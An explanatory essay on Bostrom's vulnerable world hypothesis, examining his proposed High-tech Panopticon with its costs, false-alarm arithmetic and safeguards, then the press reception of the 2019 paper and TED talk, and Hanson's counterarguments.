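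Nielsen praised Bostrom for showing that the question was valuable without claiming to know the answer. Nielsen proposed a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which, even if the world stays semi-anarchic, people are extremely unlikely to develop capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. He had implicitly believed this for most of his life, and thought many people who work on advanced technology take it for granted.

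Bostrom gave no probability for his hypothesis, but he wrote that it provides a reason for surveillance and global governance roughly in proportion to its probability. Someone who thinks the hypothesis is 50% likely to be true should therefore give the argument about ten times as much weight as someone who thinks it is 5% likely.

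## The proposed remedy: preventive policing, worldwide surveillance and global governance

Bostrom thought two new powers would protect civilisation against most black balls. Governments would need to be able to stop almost anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction, and the world would need a way to make governments cooperate even when they had strong reasons to refuse.

Since punishment wouldn't deter the apocalyptic residual, the police would have to catch these people while they were still preparing. How hard that is depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from innocent activity. Bostrom thought a state making full use of existing technology could already handle a considerable share of possible Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which a few individuals could devastate civilisation.

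### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what very intensive surveillance might look like, Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon". The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate without the inmate knowing. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. He chose the Orwellian name on purpose, as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have. It works as follows:

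1. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound.
2. Software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
3. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.
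5. If the wearer ignores repeated warnings, the police may make an arrest.

People may take the tag off only in places where other sensors can monitor them, including most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts, and it can hide faces and names until an investigator needs them. Software and human supervisors monitor the officers to prevent abuse.

The Panopticon would find the basement laboratory that David Brin's public cameras would miss, because it extends into people's homes. It would also bypass the cypherpunks' encryption, since the tag could film whatever a person typed or read.

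In a note, Bostrom suggested replacing some of the officers with a citizen jury. The system would send an anonymised feed to 100 randomly chosen people, and if at least ten of them thought it needed investigating, the authorities would get the version that identified the wearer. If each juror had a 5% chance of finding an innocent scene suspicious and a 20% chance of recognising a real plot, the jury would dismiss about 97% of the innocent scenes and pass on more than 99% of the plots. This would protect people from a single prejudiced officer, but not from a prejudice that a tenth of the population shares. It also differs from Brin's reciprocal transparency, because the jurors watch other citizens and not the authorities.

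### What it would cost

Bostrom wrote that if the cost of surveillance fell to about $140 per person per year, the whole world could be monitored continuously for less than 1% of world GDP. That is true only if world GDP is above $14,000 per person, and he didn't say how he was measuring GDP.

At market exchange rates, world output per person was $11,377 in 2019, when the final version of his paper came out, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for World*, which republishes World Bank figures. The average is higher at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poor countries, and the World Bank put it at $16,600 for 2017. The approximate figures in the table are more recent totals, from FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* and the World Bank's *Gross domestic product 2022, PPP*, divided by the world's population.

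| Year | Measure | Output per person | $140 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Market rates | $11,377 | 1.23% |
| 2024 | Market rates | $13,664 | 1.02% |
| 2025 | Market rates | about $14,400 | 0.97% |
| 2017 | Purchasing-power parity | $16,600 | 0.84% |
| 2022 | Purchasing-power parity | about $20,600 | 0.68% |

The claim was right at purchasing-power parity when he made it, but slightly wrong at market rates until 2025. Market rates are the better measure for the tags and computers, which cost much the same everywhere, while purchasing-power parity is better for the wages of local officers. Some of the improvement since 2019 is only inflation, which would also have raised the price of the system.

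The $140 is much less certain than the percentage, because Bostrom offered it as a price that would make the system affordable and did not estimate what the system would cost. It comes to 38 cents per person per day for the tag, the data connection, the computing, the officers and the drones. Poor countries would struggle to pay even that. Burundi's output in 2022 was about $830 a person, even at purchasing-power parity, so $140 would take about 17% of it. Richer countries would presumably have to cover most of the bill.

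Bostrom thought that at this price the system might save money even if no black ball ever appeared, because it would nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. These savings depend on the system working as he described.

### False alarms

Even very accurate software would flag many innocent people, because almost everyone it watched would be innocent. If one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, the group would number 8,000 in a world of 8 billion. Software that caught 99.9% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else would still flag about 8 million innocent people.

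| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 would-be attackers | 7,992 | 8 |
| Everyone else | about 8 million | about 7.99 billion |

The software flags about 1,000 innocent people for each attacker, so a person it flags is still 99.9% likely to be innocent.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to the people flagged. Bostrom considered preventively locking people up when unreliable signs suggested a greater than 1% chance that they would try to destroy a city. He thought that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The software in this example isn't accurate enough to meet even that standard. To do so, it would have to wrongly flag only 0.01% of innocent people, and governments would still imprison about 800,000 of them. Bostrom also mentioned the milder options of making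 only "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag or barring them from buying dangerous equipment.

In the full Panopticon, an alarm usually leads only to an officer taking a look. If the officers were as accurate as the software and their mistakes were unrelated to its mistakes, their check would reduce the 8 million innocent suspects to about 8,000, roughly one for each real attacker. But the mistakes probably would be related, since an amateur chemist flagged by the software may also look suspicious to an officer. The second check would also raise the number of missed attackers from 8 to about 16. The world could survive the horrific loss of 16 cities, but it might not survive 16 people who could each release a disease that killed billions.

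The tags would also run all the time, so a person could set off an alarm on any day. If the 0.1% error rate applied to each day, there would be 8 million false alarms daily, and about 31% of innocent people would set off at least one in a year. The workload would be manageable, since at five minutes per alarm it would take about 83,000 officers a day, each working an eight-hour shift. But if each of the 8,000 attackers set off one alarm during the year, only about one alarm in 365,000 would be real. An officer who checked 96 alarms a day for 230 days a year would see a real attacker about once every 16 years, and by then would be very used to dismissing alarms.

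Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel (2018) argued in a talk on surveillance that automation could help here, because nobody knows how often an individual police officer's suspicions are correct, but engineers can measure a facial recognition system's error rate and the public can then debate whether it is too high. This works for faces because there are millions to test on. But there are very few known cases of people trying to destroy civilisation, so nobody could confirm that software catches 99.9% of such people.

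### Which dangers need which remedy

Preventive policing deals with individuals and global governance deals with states, so the right remedy depends on who would cause the disaster.

| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes (Type-1) | Essential, to stop individual attackers | Needed if some states won't police their own people |
| Safe first strike (Type-2a) | Little direct help, and possibly harmful | Essential, to ban the weapons and inspect for them |
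| Worse global warming (Type-2b) | Ordinary enforcement is enough | Essential, to make every state take part |
| Surprising strangelets (Type-0) | Little help | Little help, since well-coordinated people would make the same mistake |

Limiting global warming doesn't require tags because emissions build up slowly. A government can fine polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter much if a few escape punishment. Bostrom thought other Type-2b dangers might need much closer surveillance. One example was a "runaway mob" that kills anyone who refuses to join and so keeps growing. Many states already struggle to control organised crime, and he also imagined an invention, perhaps a financial scheme using cryptography, that would make criminal organisations far easier to expand.

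Domestic surveillance could make war between states more likely or more destructive. Bostrom noted that the bloodiest wars have depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and persuade its population. Better monitoring might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he thought it equally plausible that stronger policing would make Type-2a dangers worse unless states also had a reliable way to settle their disputes.

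Bostrom wrote that with effective global governance, the solution to a safe first strike "becomes trivial". The global authority would order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and would carry out inspections as intrusive as necessary. It might keep some weapons of its own in case a state rearmed. The solution is trivial mainly because Bostrom defined effective governance as the ability to solve such problems. The Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed nearly the same arrangement, and it failed because Stalin didn't trust the authority that would run it.

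### States that refuse

Some dangers would require both preventive policing and global governance. Suppose one malicious use of a new biological technique could start a pandemic that killed billions. Every country would then need controls that worked almost perfectly, because an attacker could operate from whichever country had the weakest controls. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had an independent 99% chance of adopting such controls, the chance of all of them doing so would be 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14%.

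Bostrom concluded that a state that refused to watch its citizens closely enough would be a "delinquent member of the international community", even if it governed well in every other way and refused because its constitution protected privacy. He compared it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, though it would put far more people at risk. In 2002 he had argued that a government lost its sovereign claim to be left alone by developing a dangerous technology without adequate controls. His later argument extends this, so that a government could lose that claim simply through inadequate surveillance.

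If the danger is as great as Bostrom supposed, other states would have a serious complaint against a country that refused to use the tags. But that country would also be the obvious refuge for people who wanted to escape them, so enforcing the system everywhere would remove the option of leaving, which Ilya Somin thought people needed.

Bostrom didn't think the authority had to be a world government. He wrote that, for the vulnerable world hypothesis, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. The hypothesis also doesn't require the methods to be fully legitimate. Bostrom was separating what the argument requires from what people might want for other reasons, such as consent or fairness, and was not recommending such dominance.

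He also limited the argument to surveillance that can stop acts nearly everyone strongly opposes, and to global institutions that can prevent devastation. It doesn't support a general power to regulate people or to make states cooperate on everything. But a camera that can detect someone preparing a pathogen can also detect someone printing a leaflet, and a superpower strong enough to disarm every other state could demand much more than disarmament. A rival that saw another state approaching this kind of dominance would also have a reason to arm or attack first, which could cause the kind of war the arrangement was supposed to prevent.

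### Why not wait?

The obvious compromise is to wait until a black ball appears and take drastic measures then. Bostrom doubted that there would be time.

Bostrom's historical evidence was the Cold War. Both superpowers knew for decades that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. Giving up most of their weapons would have greatly reduced the danger and saved a lot of money, since he estimated that the world spent well over $10 trillion, in 2018 dollars, on nuclear arms. He called the argument that governments would have tried harder if the risk had been greater "shaky ground", because a worse weapon might also give states stronger reasons to cheat. He acknowledged that governments had dealt successfully with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

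International agreements are slow because governments have to understand the problem, negotiate terms, overcome opposition at home and set up institutions. By the time one reluctant country has agreed, another may have changed its mind. A surveillance system would also take years to build, but the warning could be very short. Bostrom imagined that a leading biology laboratory published a result last week, and that a blogger looking for readers is now explaining how anyone could use it to commit mass murder. Governments might then have days or even hours to act.

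He therefore suggested that it might be possible to build the means of intensive surveillance and interception in advance and leave them mostly unused. In his terms, this would already remove one part of the semi-anarchic default condition, since governments would have the capacity to prevent an attack even if they weren't yet using it.

Surveillance might also expand even if nobody set out to prepare for a black ball. Bostrom thought people might accept more and more monitoring because it was convenient or profitable, or because it prevented crimes that outrage the public, until universal surveillance required only a small further step. He saw no comparable trend towards effective global governance.

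### Turnkey totalitarianism

A system that is ready but switched off could still be misused later. Bostrom quoted Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, who had imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the authorities could activate only with a warrant. The government might obey the rules for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would give a powerful weapon to any later government that wanted to abuse them. Bostrom called this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepted that building such a system means taking that risk, even if nobody intends to use it that way.

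He gave three replies. Designers could add safeguards. A system built carefully in calm times could reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism, because it might prevent a worse system that frightened governments would otherwise build in a crisis. And even if it increased that risk, the protection might be worth it.

The second reply is plausible, since governments often expand their powers after attacks. But a careful system may not prevent a worse one, because in a crisis a frightened government could remove the system's safeguards much more quickly than it could build a new system.

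Bostrom gave no figures for the last reply, but a simple calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose there is a 5% chance this century of a black ball that arrives too suddenly for anyone to build defences, and the standby system has an 80% chance of stopping the disaster. Building it then reduces the risk of devastation by 4 percentage points. If totalitarian rule would be equally bad, the system is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of such rule by less than 4 points. If permanent tyranny would be ten times as bad as a disaster from which humanity could recover, the limit falls to 0.4 points. Nobody knows these numbers well enough to say whether the system would be worthwhile.

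### Structured transparency

Bostrom had in mind a safeguard called "structured transparency", a name Eric Drexler had suggested. Several independent parties would have to approve before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information they legitimately needed. Bostrom thought there might be "no fundamental barrier" to a surveillance system that was very good at its official job and fairly hard to misuse.

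Garfinkel explained the idea with the example of a bomb-sniffing dog. Without a dog, an officer must either search a bag and see everything in it or learn nothing about its contents. A perfect dog would reveal only whether there was a bomb. The owner could also hear whether the dog had barked, so the officer couldn't easily lie about it.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general framework with five components and explains them using the example of a letter. The last column of the table applies the components to Bostrom's tags.

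| Component | In a letter | In a surveillance system |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope hides the contents from the postal service | Software analyses footage that its operators can't watch |
| Output privacy | The writer leaves out private details | An alarm reveals the threat and nothing else about the wearer |
| Input verification | A signature shows who wrote it | The tag proves that the footage is genuine |
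| Output verification | A wax seal shows that nobody has altered it | Auditors confirm that the approved software raised the alarm |
| Flow governance | It travels in a safe that only the recipient can open | Several bodies must agree before anyone changes what the software looks for |

They also gave three reasons why this is difficult with ordinary records. Someone who receives a copy of information can usually do anything with it. Useful facts also come bundled with irrelevant ones, as when a driver's licence shows a doorman a customer's address as well as their age. And an inspector who checks for abuse needs access to the data, and could abuse it too. Trask and colleagues thought that cryptography could largely solve the last two problems, but that nothing could completely solve the first.

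One of the main tools is secure multiparty computation, which lets several organisations calculate something from their combined data without showing the data to one another. Garfinkel's example was a person who robs three banks. The police could collect the records of every phone near each bank, which might cover tens of thousands of people, and look for a number that appears in all three sets. Researchers showed in 2014 that the phone companies could instead run the comparison on encrypted records, so the police would learn only the one or two matching names. Another technique, the zero-knowledge proof, could let an agency prove it was following an approved procedure without publishing details criminals could exploit.

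The bank search works well because the police know exactly what to search for. The signs that someone is preparing an unknown weapon are much harder to specify. In *Security without Dystopia* (2024), Drexler proposed letting AI systems search all the raw data inside a secure boundary and report only specific threats. Human investigators would get a limited number of queries, each tied to a particular case, and could be allowed more if they had strong evidence. Several keyholders would have to approve sensitive steps.

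A query budget would stop officials from looking through everyone's lives, but it would also limit how many alarms they could check. If the software flagged 8 million people and the budget allowed a million queries, investigators would have to ignore seven out of eight alarms or make the software less sensitive. Machines would still be watching everybody, which some people would mind much less than being watched by a police officer, but anyone who objects to universal monitoring as such would still object.

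Multiple keyholders offer more protection the more independent they are. Suppose a system needs three of its five keyholders to approve a search, and each has a 10% chance of being corrupt. If their corruption is unrelated, the chance that at least three are corrupt is under 1%. But a government that can arrest or threaten one keyholder can probably do the same to the other four. Keyholders in different countries would be safer, provided that no single power dominated all of them. This is another reason to doubt that a dominant superpower would be a satisfactory solution.

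Other privacy tools are poorly suited to preventive policing. Differential privacy adds measured noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person. That is excellent for tracking a disease through a city, but the police would need to identify the individual. Computing on encrypted data is slow. Trask and colleagues warned that one method, homomorphic encryption, requires heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, so it is hard to imagine using it on continuous video from 8 billion people for 38 cents a day each.

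The newer practical work is much smaller and mostly examines companies' systems. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe software from OpenMined, a non-profit with which Trask and several of his co-authors were affiliated. Outsiders have used it to study social media recommendation algorithms, and the UK AI Safety Institute has used it to evaluate advanced AI models, in both cases without exposing sensitive information. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) applies the five components to similar tests of AI models. These projects show that some of the tools work outside the laboratory for examining organisations that agree to take part, which is very different from secretly searching for people who are trying to avoid detection.

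The same techniques might help with treaties. Garfinkel pointed out that weapons inspections can expose military or commercial secrets, which gives governments a reason to refuse them. Cryptographers and physicists have worked on ways to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. Drexler noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted limited inspections and surveillance flights even as enemies, because each side controlled how much the other could see.

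None of this determines what the system is used for. Trask and colleagues called their tools "morally agnostic" and said people should always ask for whom an information flow is ideal. A dictatorship could use a well-designed system to identify dissidents while revealing nothing about anyone else. Bostrom added in a note that a well-meant system might have flaws that appeared only after a period of normal use, or might lead others to imitate it without the safeguards.

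### A reason in favour, and some smaller steps

Bostrom called his conclusion a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance. In philosophy, this means a genuine reason that other reasons may outweigh. The pain of an operation is a pro tanto reason to avoid it, even for a patient who should have it.

He said very little about the opposing reasons, partly because he thought they were already well known, and warned readers not to take this as a sign that they were weak. Despots could use the system to prevent revolts. An intolerant majority could use it against people with unusual lives or opinions, and people who knew that everything was on record might become timid and conventional. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. There could also be benefits unrelated to black balls, including less crime,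 fewer wars and more trade. Bostrom offered no judgement on the overall balance. (Readers soon disagreed about how much of a recommendation this amounted to.)

In practice, he suggested that it might be prudent to begin with the areas where black balls seem most likely, especially biotechnology:

- Governments could track dangerous materials and equipment, and license amateur genetic engineering.
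- A small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers wouldn't need their own synthesis machines. Suppliers could also check more carefully who their customers are.
- Certain laboratories could monitor their scientists, make more use of background checks and protect whistleblowers better.
- Research funders could ask whether a finding would make things easier for terrorists, as well as whether the experiment is safe for the people doing it.
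- Countries could strengthen the treaty banning biological weapons and raise safety standards worldwide.
- Public money could favour protective work, such as monitoring outbreaks and improving air filters.

The United States had already tightened its vetting of people who work with dangerous pathogens after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Bostrom saw two weaknesses in the existing controls. Countries hadn't coordinated their rules, so an attacker could look for a country with laxer ones, and the controls focused on samples of microbes, although information and equipment were becoming the greater danger.

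Watching laboratories would be far less intrusive than watching everyone. If 100,000 people worldwide worked in the most sensitive laboratories, the software from the earlier example would wrongly flag about 100 of them instead of 8 million people. The workers would also have chosen the job knowing the conditions. But this monitoring works only while an attacker needs a laboratory. Bostrom warned that such measures cover only some of the dangers and might protect people only temporarily, because techniques that need specialists today may later become easy enough for almost anyone to use at home.

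## How the press and the public received the 2019 paper and the TED talk

Reporters wrote mostly about the freedom tag and gave little attention to Bostrom's modest proposals for laboratories. In April 2019, after he described the tag at a TED conference, several outlets ran headlines saying that an Oxford philosopher thought mass surveillance might save humanity. Bostrom said this wasn't quite his argument, and years later readers were still disputing what he had meant.

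### From the working paper to TED

The early coverage was fairly careful. In her Vox article *How technological progress is making it likelier than ever that humans will destroy ourselves*, Piper (2018) described the danger and the possible remedies, including a global surveillance state. She doubted that watching everyone would work as well as Bostrom hoped, because police could still enforce laws selectively and governments could still ban harmless conduct. Christine Peterson had made a similar objection to David Brin twenty years earlier. Piper also reported Robin Hanson's worry that a stronger global authority would be a single point of failure.

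The following month, an Indian technology magazine reported in a headline that a world government could prevent an "AI Doomsday". AI was only one of Bostrom's examples, and he hadn't said the authority must be a world government.

One early reader praised the paper but predicted that journalists would treat the High-tech Panopticon as a policy recommendation, especially because Bostrom had estimated its cost and discussed its benefits. The reader suggested making the passage duller. Another reader had shared this worry but was now a little less worried, having seen only one press report, a nuanced one in the Financial Times.

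The podcaster Sam Harris interviewed Bostrom in March 2019. In *Will We Destroy the Future?*, Harris (2019) listed "the possible need for 'turnkey totalitarianism'" among about a dozen topics, along with nuclear deterrence and the simulation argument. Bostrom had used "turnkey totalitarianism" in the paper for the danger of building a surveillance system and leaving it switched off, but Harris's summary makes it sound like something the world might have to adopt.

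The day before the TED talk, The Next Web's *Oxford philosopher's newest hypothesis predicts the rise of super villains* (2019) joked that all people had to do was stop Google, agree on morals, create a surveillance state and set up a one-world government. Bostrom had listed these four approaches as possibilities and argued that the first two wouldn't offer general protection. The Next Web also told readers that he wasn't endorsing the hypothesis as correct, which several more serious reports left out.

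### On stage in Vancouver

Chris Anderson, the head of TED, interviewed Bostrom on stage on 17 April. They mostly discussed the urn and the different kinds of vulnerability. The discussion of surveillance fills less than a tenth of Amara's full transcript, *How civilization could destroy itself*.

When Anderson remarked that mass surveillance wasn't a popular term, Bostrom pointed out the necklace on display and joked that calling it a "freedom tag" would "make it go down better". The audience laughed. Bostrom immediately added that the idea involved huge problems and risks, and said they might come back to those.

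They came back to them only briefly. Anderson suggested that people had always centralised power as technology made them more dangerous, and that the same logic might now lead to some form of global governance. Bostrom agreed that political units had grown, but wanted to stress the "huge downsides and indeed, massive risks" of both surveillance and global governance. He said he was only pointing out that the world might be one in which nothing else could save people from a black ball. (In the transcript he says this could be so "if we are lucky", which is probably a slip for "unlucky". Reporters repeated it.)

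Bostrom told the audience that surveillance was dangerous, but he didn't mention the safeguards from his paper, such as hiding people's identities or requiring several independent parties to approve the system's use.

The most practical exchange was about DNA. Anderson doubted that the world should rush to put a DNA printer in every home and school laboratory, and wanted countries to negotiate strict rules. Bostrom agreed and suggested that four or five places in the world might make DNA to order, which would give governments a few points to control if they ever needed to, without requiring anyone to wear a camera.

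Anderson ended by asking how likely it was that humanity was doomed. Bostrom wouldn't give a figure, because it would depend on what counted as doom and whose doom Anderson meant. He called himself a "frightened optimist".

### "The only way to save humanity"

Two days later, the technology site Futurism reported that Bostrom had argued mass surveillance "will be necessary" to stop an invention from destroying humanity. The headline was "Professor: Total surveillance is the only way to save humanity". Business Insider, which Futurism cited, had written more cautiously that he thought it "might be the only way".

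Neither headline included Bostrom's condition that surveillance would be necessary if somebody invented a certain kind of black ball. Suppose a reader sees a 50% chance that there is a black ball, a 40% chance that individuals could use it if it exists, and a 50% chance that no defence or narrower control would stop them. This reader would put the chance that the world will need mass surveillance at 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%, and could agree with every step of the paper while finding the headlines badly misleading.

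Futurism also wrote that if the choice was between constant monitoring and the end of civilisation, Bostrom seemed to prefer the monitoring. That is a fair account of his view, and many people would presumably choose the same, though they disagree about whether they will ever face that choice. The article ended with his warning about massive risks but left out the conversation about DNA.

*Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity* (BillK, 2019), a post to the Extropians' successor mailing list, quoted at length from Mike Brown's report for the website Inverse. Brown called Bostrom's ideas "a chilling set of proposals" and suggested that the best response might be to hope that nobody ever discovers a technology that could destroy civilization. Bostrom had described this hope as humanity's present strategy, and had written the paper partly to show how weak it was.

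Brown also wrongly gave $140 as the cost of each tag, when Bostrom had meant the cost of monitoring one person for a year. Ten years of monitoring would come to $1,400 a person, so Brown made the system sound much cheaper than it would be.

BillK added one line to the extract, asking whether this was another reason for the "Great Silence", the absence of any sign of alien civilisations. The question could mean that aliens had destroyed themselves, or that they had survived under governments that kept them quiet. Hal Finney and others on the old list had worked on ways to escape much weaker surveillance. BillK's message contained no protest, but one short message can't show how far opinion on the list had changed.

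A writer on the survivalist site The Organic Prepper was angrier. Under the byline Dagny Taggart (the heroine of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*), the writer called the plan "very Orwellian" and objected especially to artificial intelligence monitoring people, but acknowledged that Bostrom had seen how badly things could go wrong. Bostrom had invited the comparison with Orwell by choosing the name "freedom tag".

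### Bostrom's reply in Cherwell

On 27 April, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell published *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. The article reported that Bostrom had argued for mass surveillance and suggested putting tags on everyone. It also described software that would look for signs of a black-ball "idea", which makes the system sound like thought police. The software Bostrom imagined would look for suspicious activities, such as preparing a weapon, although nothing would prevent a government from using it to look for opinions too.

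But Cherwell had also asked Bostrom about the paper, and he answered that it "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said that, according to the paper, two features of the present world order leave it vulnerable, and a general ability to protect civilisation would require very effective preventive policing, supported by mass surveillance, as well as better ways to resolve the worst conflicts between states. Although Cherwell's headline was much like those in the professional press, its student journalist got a clearer statement of his position than most professional journalists did.

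In May 2019, RealClearBooks reproduced the opening of a Wired interview with Bostrom under the title *Technology That Could End Humanity*. It began with Thomas Malthus's prediction of mass starvation rather than with surveillance cameras. The farming methods that helped prevent starvation also eroded soil and contributed to climate change. They are a good example of a grey ball, and probably a better introduction to the urn than the necklace.

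People who had seen only the headlines would have expected a campaign for surveillance, but Oxford's humanities division and TED didn't mention surveillance in their summaries of the work. The division recommended Bostrom's paper and its "lively session" at TED. When TED released the recording, *How civilization could destroy itself* (Bostrom, 2019), in December, it called the conversation "surprisingly light-hearted" and promised ways to prevent humanity's demise, but didn't name them.

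### The Aeon essay

In February 2021, Bostrom and van der Merwe retold the argument for the online magazine Aeon. A German publisher had already published the paper as a book, so it was reaching well beyond the readers of a policy journal.

Bostrom and van der Merwe were blunter about the drawbacks in the Aeon version, where they referred to "massive privacy invasions and civil rights violations" and admitted that none of the remedies seemed very appealing. They left out the $140 price and the suggestion that the system might pay for itself. They also explained the tag's Orwellian name, which Bostrom had only joked about on stage.

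The Aeon essay also connected the hypothesis to Bostrom's earlier work. He and van der Merwe used "effective global governance" to mean a singleton, and they took no position on which form of singleton would be best. The remark was brief, but it made the remedy for a vulnerable world the same kind of order that Bostrom had been writing about since 1998. It also left unclear, as his earlier work had, whether that order meant a treaty or a dominant superpower.

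### Did Bostrom recommend surveillance?

Bostrom gave no verdict on the hypothesis or the remedies, and he said that the ideas would need further analysis before they could settle any policy.

The text around these disclaimers is less neutral. The journal article opens with a box headed "Policy Implications", in which Bostrom wrote that civilisation would need worldwide real-time surveillance to have a general ability to deal with inventions that let individuals cause mass destruction. In some cases, he added, the system would have to exist before the invention did. This claim is conditional, and the paper does not plainly recommend surveillance. It does plainly recommend work on global cooperation. Bostrom wrote that people "should use times of relative peace" to build better ways of settling international disputes, as a squirrel stores nuts for the winter.

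Bostrom also called protection from black balls "a considerable reason in favor" of both surveillance and global governance. This is an argument for surveillance in the ordinary sense of "argument", even though he didn't say whether it should outweigh the arguments against it. It could persuade an official who narrowly opposed a standby surveillance system to support one, while a firmer opponent would still reject it.

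His argument about timing also makes the conditional claim more practical than it looks. If it would be too late to start building the system once a black ball appeared, people have to decide in advance, so a reader who accepts the argument has a reason to consider building it now.

Bostrom ended by advising anyone in a position to influence policing capacity or global governance to consider that fundamental changes "may be the only way to achieve a general ability" to stabilise civilisation. He advised them only to consider this, and the word "general" leaves room for narrower measures against particular dangers. In Aeon, Bostrom and van der Merwe replaced "one" with "you" and dropped "general ability", which made the advice more direct and less qualified. The advice is also strange because Bostrom had deliberately left out most of the case against the changes, so an official who followed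 it would have his help in understanding the benefits but not most of the dangers.

The researcher Carla Zoe Cremer, who with Luke Kemp had described the paper as arguing for extreme surveillance, defended that description in an online discussion. She thought it mattered who Bostrom's readers were and how they understood him, not whether he was speculating or really wanted such a system. She pointed out that he had published in a policy journal, with the box at the top, and that the Aeon essay ended with advice to people in power. She also said that his interviews with Harris and at TED had centred on turnkey totalitarianism.

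Her points about the journal and the closing advice are sound, but she exaggerates the one about the interviews. Harris listed turnkey totalitarianism as one topic among many, and the phrase doesn't appear in the TED transcript. Her broader concern about readers has better support, since even two readers who weren't hostile to Bostrom turned his conditional claim into a proposal. When Xiaohu Zhu translated the working paper into Chinese as *弱势世界假设* (Bostrom, 2018), he wrote in the foreword that "we need to improve" preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom's abstract had said only that stabilising a vulnerable world would require this. In a 2022 discussion of the paper on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, a reader who found the danger convincing called the Panopticon "his proposed solution". The reader expected activists to take it over within ten years and use it to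 punish offensive speech.

One critic replied to Cremer that leaving out Bostrom's hedging was misleading, and that it would have been fairer to report it and then argue that he had paid too little attention to the risks. Another participant sided with Cremer, arguing that effective altruists can't use a text to guide policy and then excuse it as abstract philosophy when someone objects. This participant thought six sentences on the possible harms were far too few for a policy article, and wanted Bostrom either to label the article as philosophy or to discuss the real history of totalitarian surveillance.

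The count of six covers only the main paragraph on harms. Bostrom also discussed the danger of a standby system and the safeguards that might reduce it. But he didn't examine how any real police state had used its files. Officials would have learned much more from that than from another imaginary case.

The critic was right about what Bostrom wrote, although Cremer was also right that many people would read it differently. Bostrom did not recommend building the Panopticon, and the headline calling total surveillance the only way to save humanity was wrong. But he did argue that people should view surveillance more favourably than they otherwise would, and he addressed this argument partly to people who could act on it. Business Insider's "might be the only way" would have been accurate if the headline had also mentioned the kind of invention that would make surveillance the only way.

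In November 2023, Bostrom told Florence Read of UnHerd that a powerful enough regime might use AI to make itself immune to overthrow. Governments could already collect huge numbers of messages and phone calls, he said, but had too few analysts to read them all. AI could work out what every citizen thought of the leader and write propaganda tailored to each person. He still counted permanent global tyranny among the possible existential catastrophes.

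## Arguments against the vulnerable world hypothesis

Robin Hanson responded to Bostrom's working paper in November 2018. He first questioned whether small groups were becoming more dangerous.

### The missing trend

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson acknowledged that Bostrom hadn't claimed the world was already vulnerable. But many people in the technology industry were claiming that it was, because guns, bombs, poisons, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes were letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage. Hanson was sceptical, and had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms.

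He soon added two remarks by other people. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, had written in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg had just plotted an index of weapons' theoretical lethality, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But a nuclear weapon and an AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need big support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. This was a significant admission from him, as he had warned the Extropians twenty years earlier that one "crazy" might eventually be able to kill everyone.

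Kelly's claim is probably too strong. In 2015 a co-pilot deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner and killed 149 other people. One person in Roman times would have found it hard to kill that many without setting fire to a crowded building. But any increase in the number of people one person can kill is tiny compared with the billion or so deaths that Bostrom's threshold requires. Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to prepare, but its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about a dozen people.

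Sandberg's comparison is flawed because it uses average cost. Nielsen calculated that one American hydrogen bomb cost about $8,000, in 2023 dollars, per thousand tons of TNT equivalent. That is very cheap, but only for a government that already has the factories. A terrorist group with $10 million can't buy one two-thousandth of the Manhattan Project and get one two-thousandth of the destruction. The cost of the first bomb holds small groups back, and Bostrom's "easy nukes" would remove that obstacle. One of Hanson's readers added that thieves would also avoid the cost of the factory.

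A data series might also give no warning. A chart of the largest explosions up to 1944 wouldn't have predicted Hiroshima. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argued that deeper understanding gives ordinary people more power to do both good and harm. He asked whether it will one day produce "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that a small group with a typical education could follow cheaply to do catastrophic damage. He thought such recipes would probably turn up eventually, but he offered this as a rough model and had no data series either. He also pointed out, correctly, that anyone who knows a detailed route to catastrophe has a good reason not to publish it, which makes his view very hard to check.

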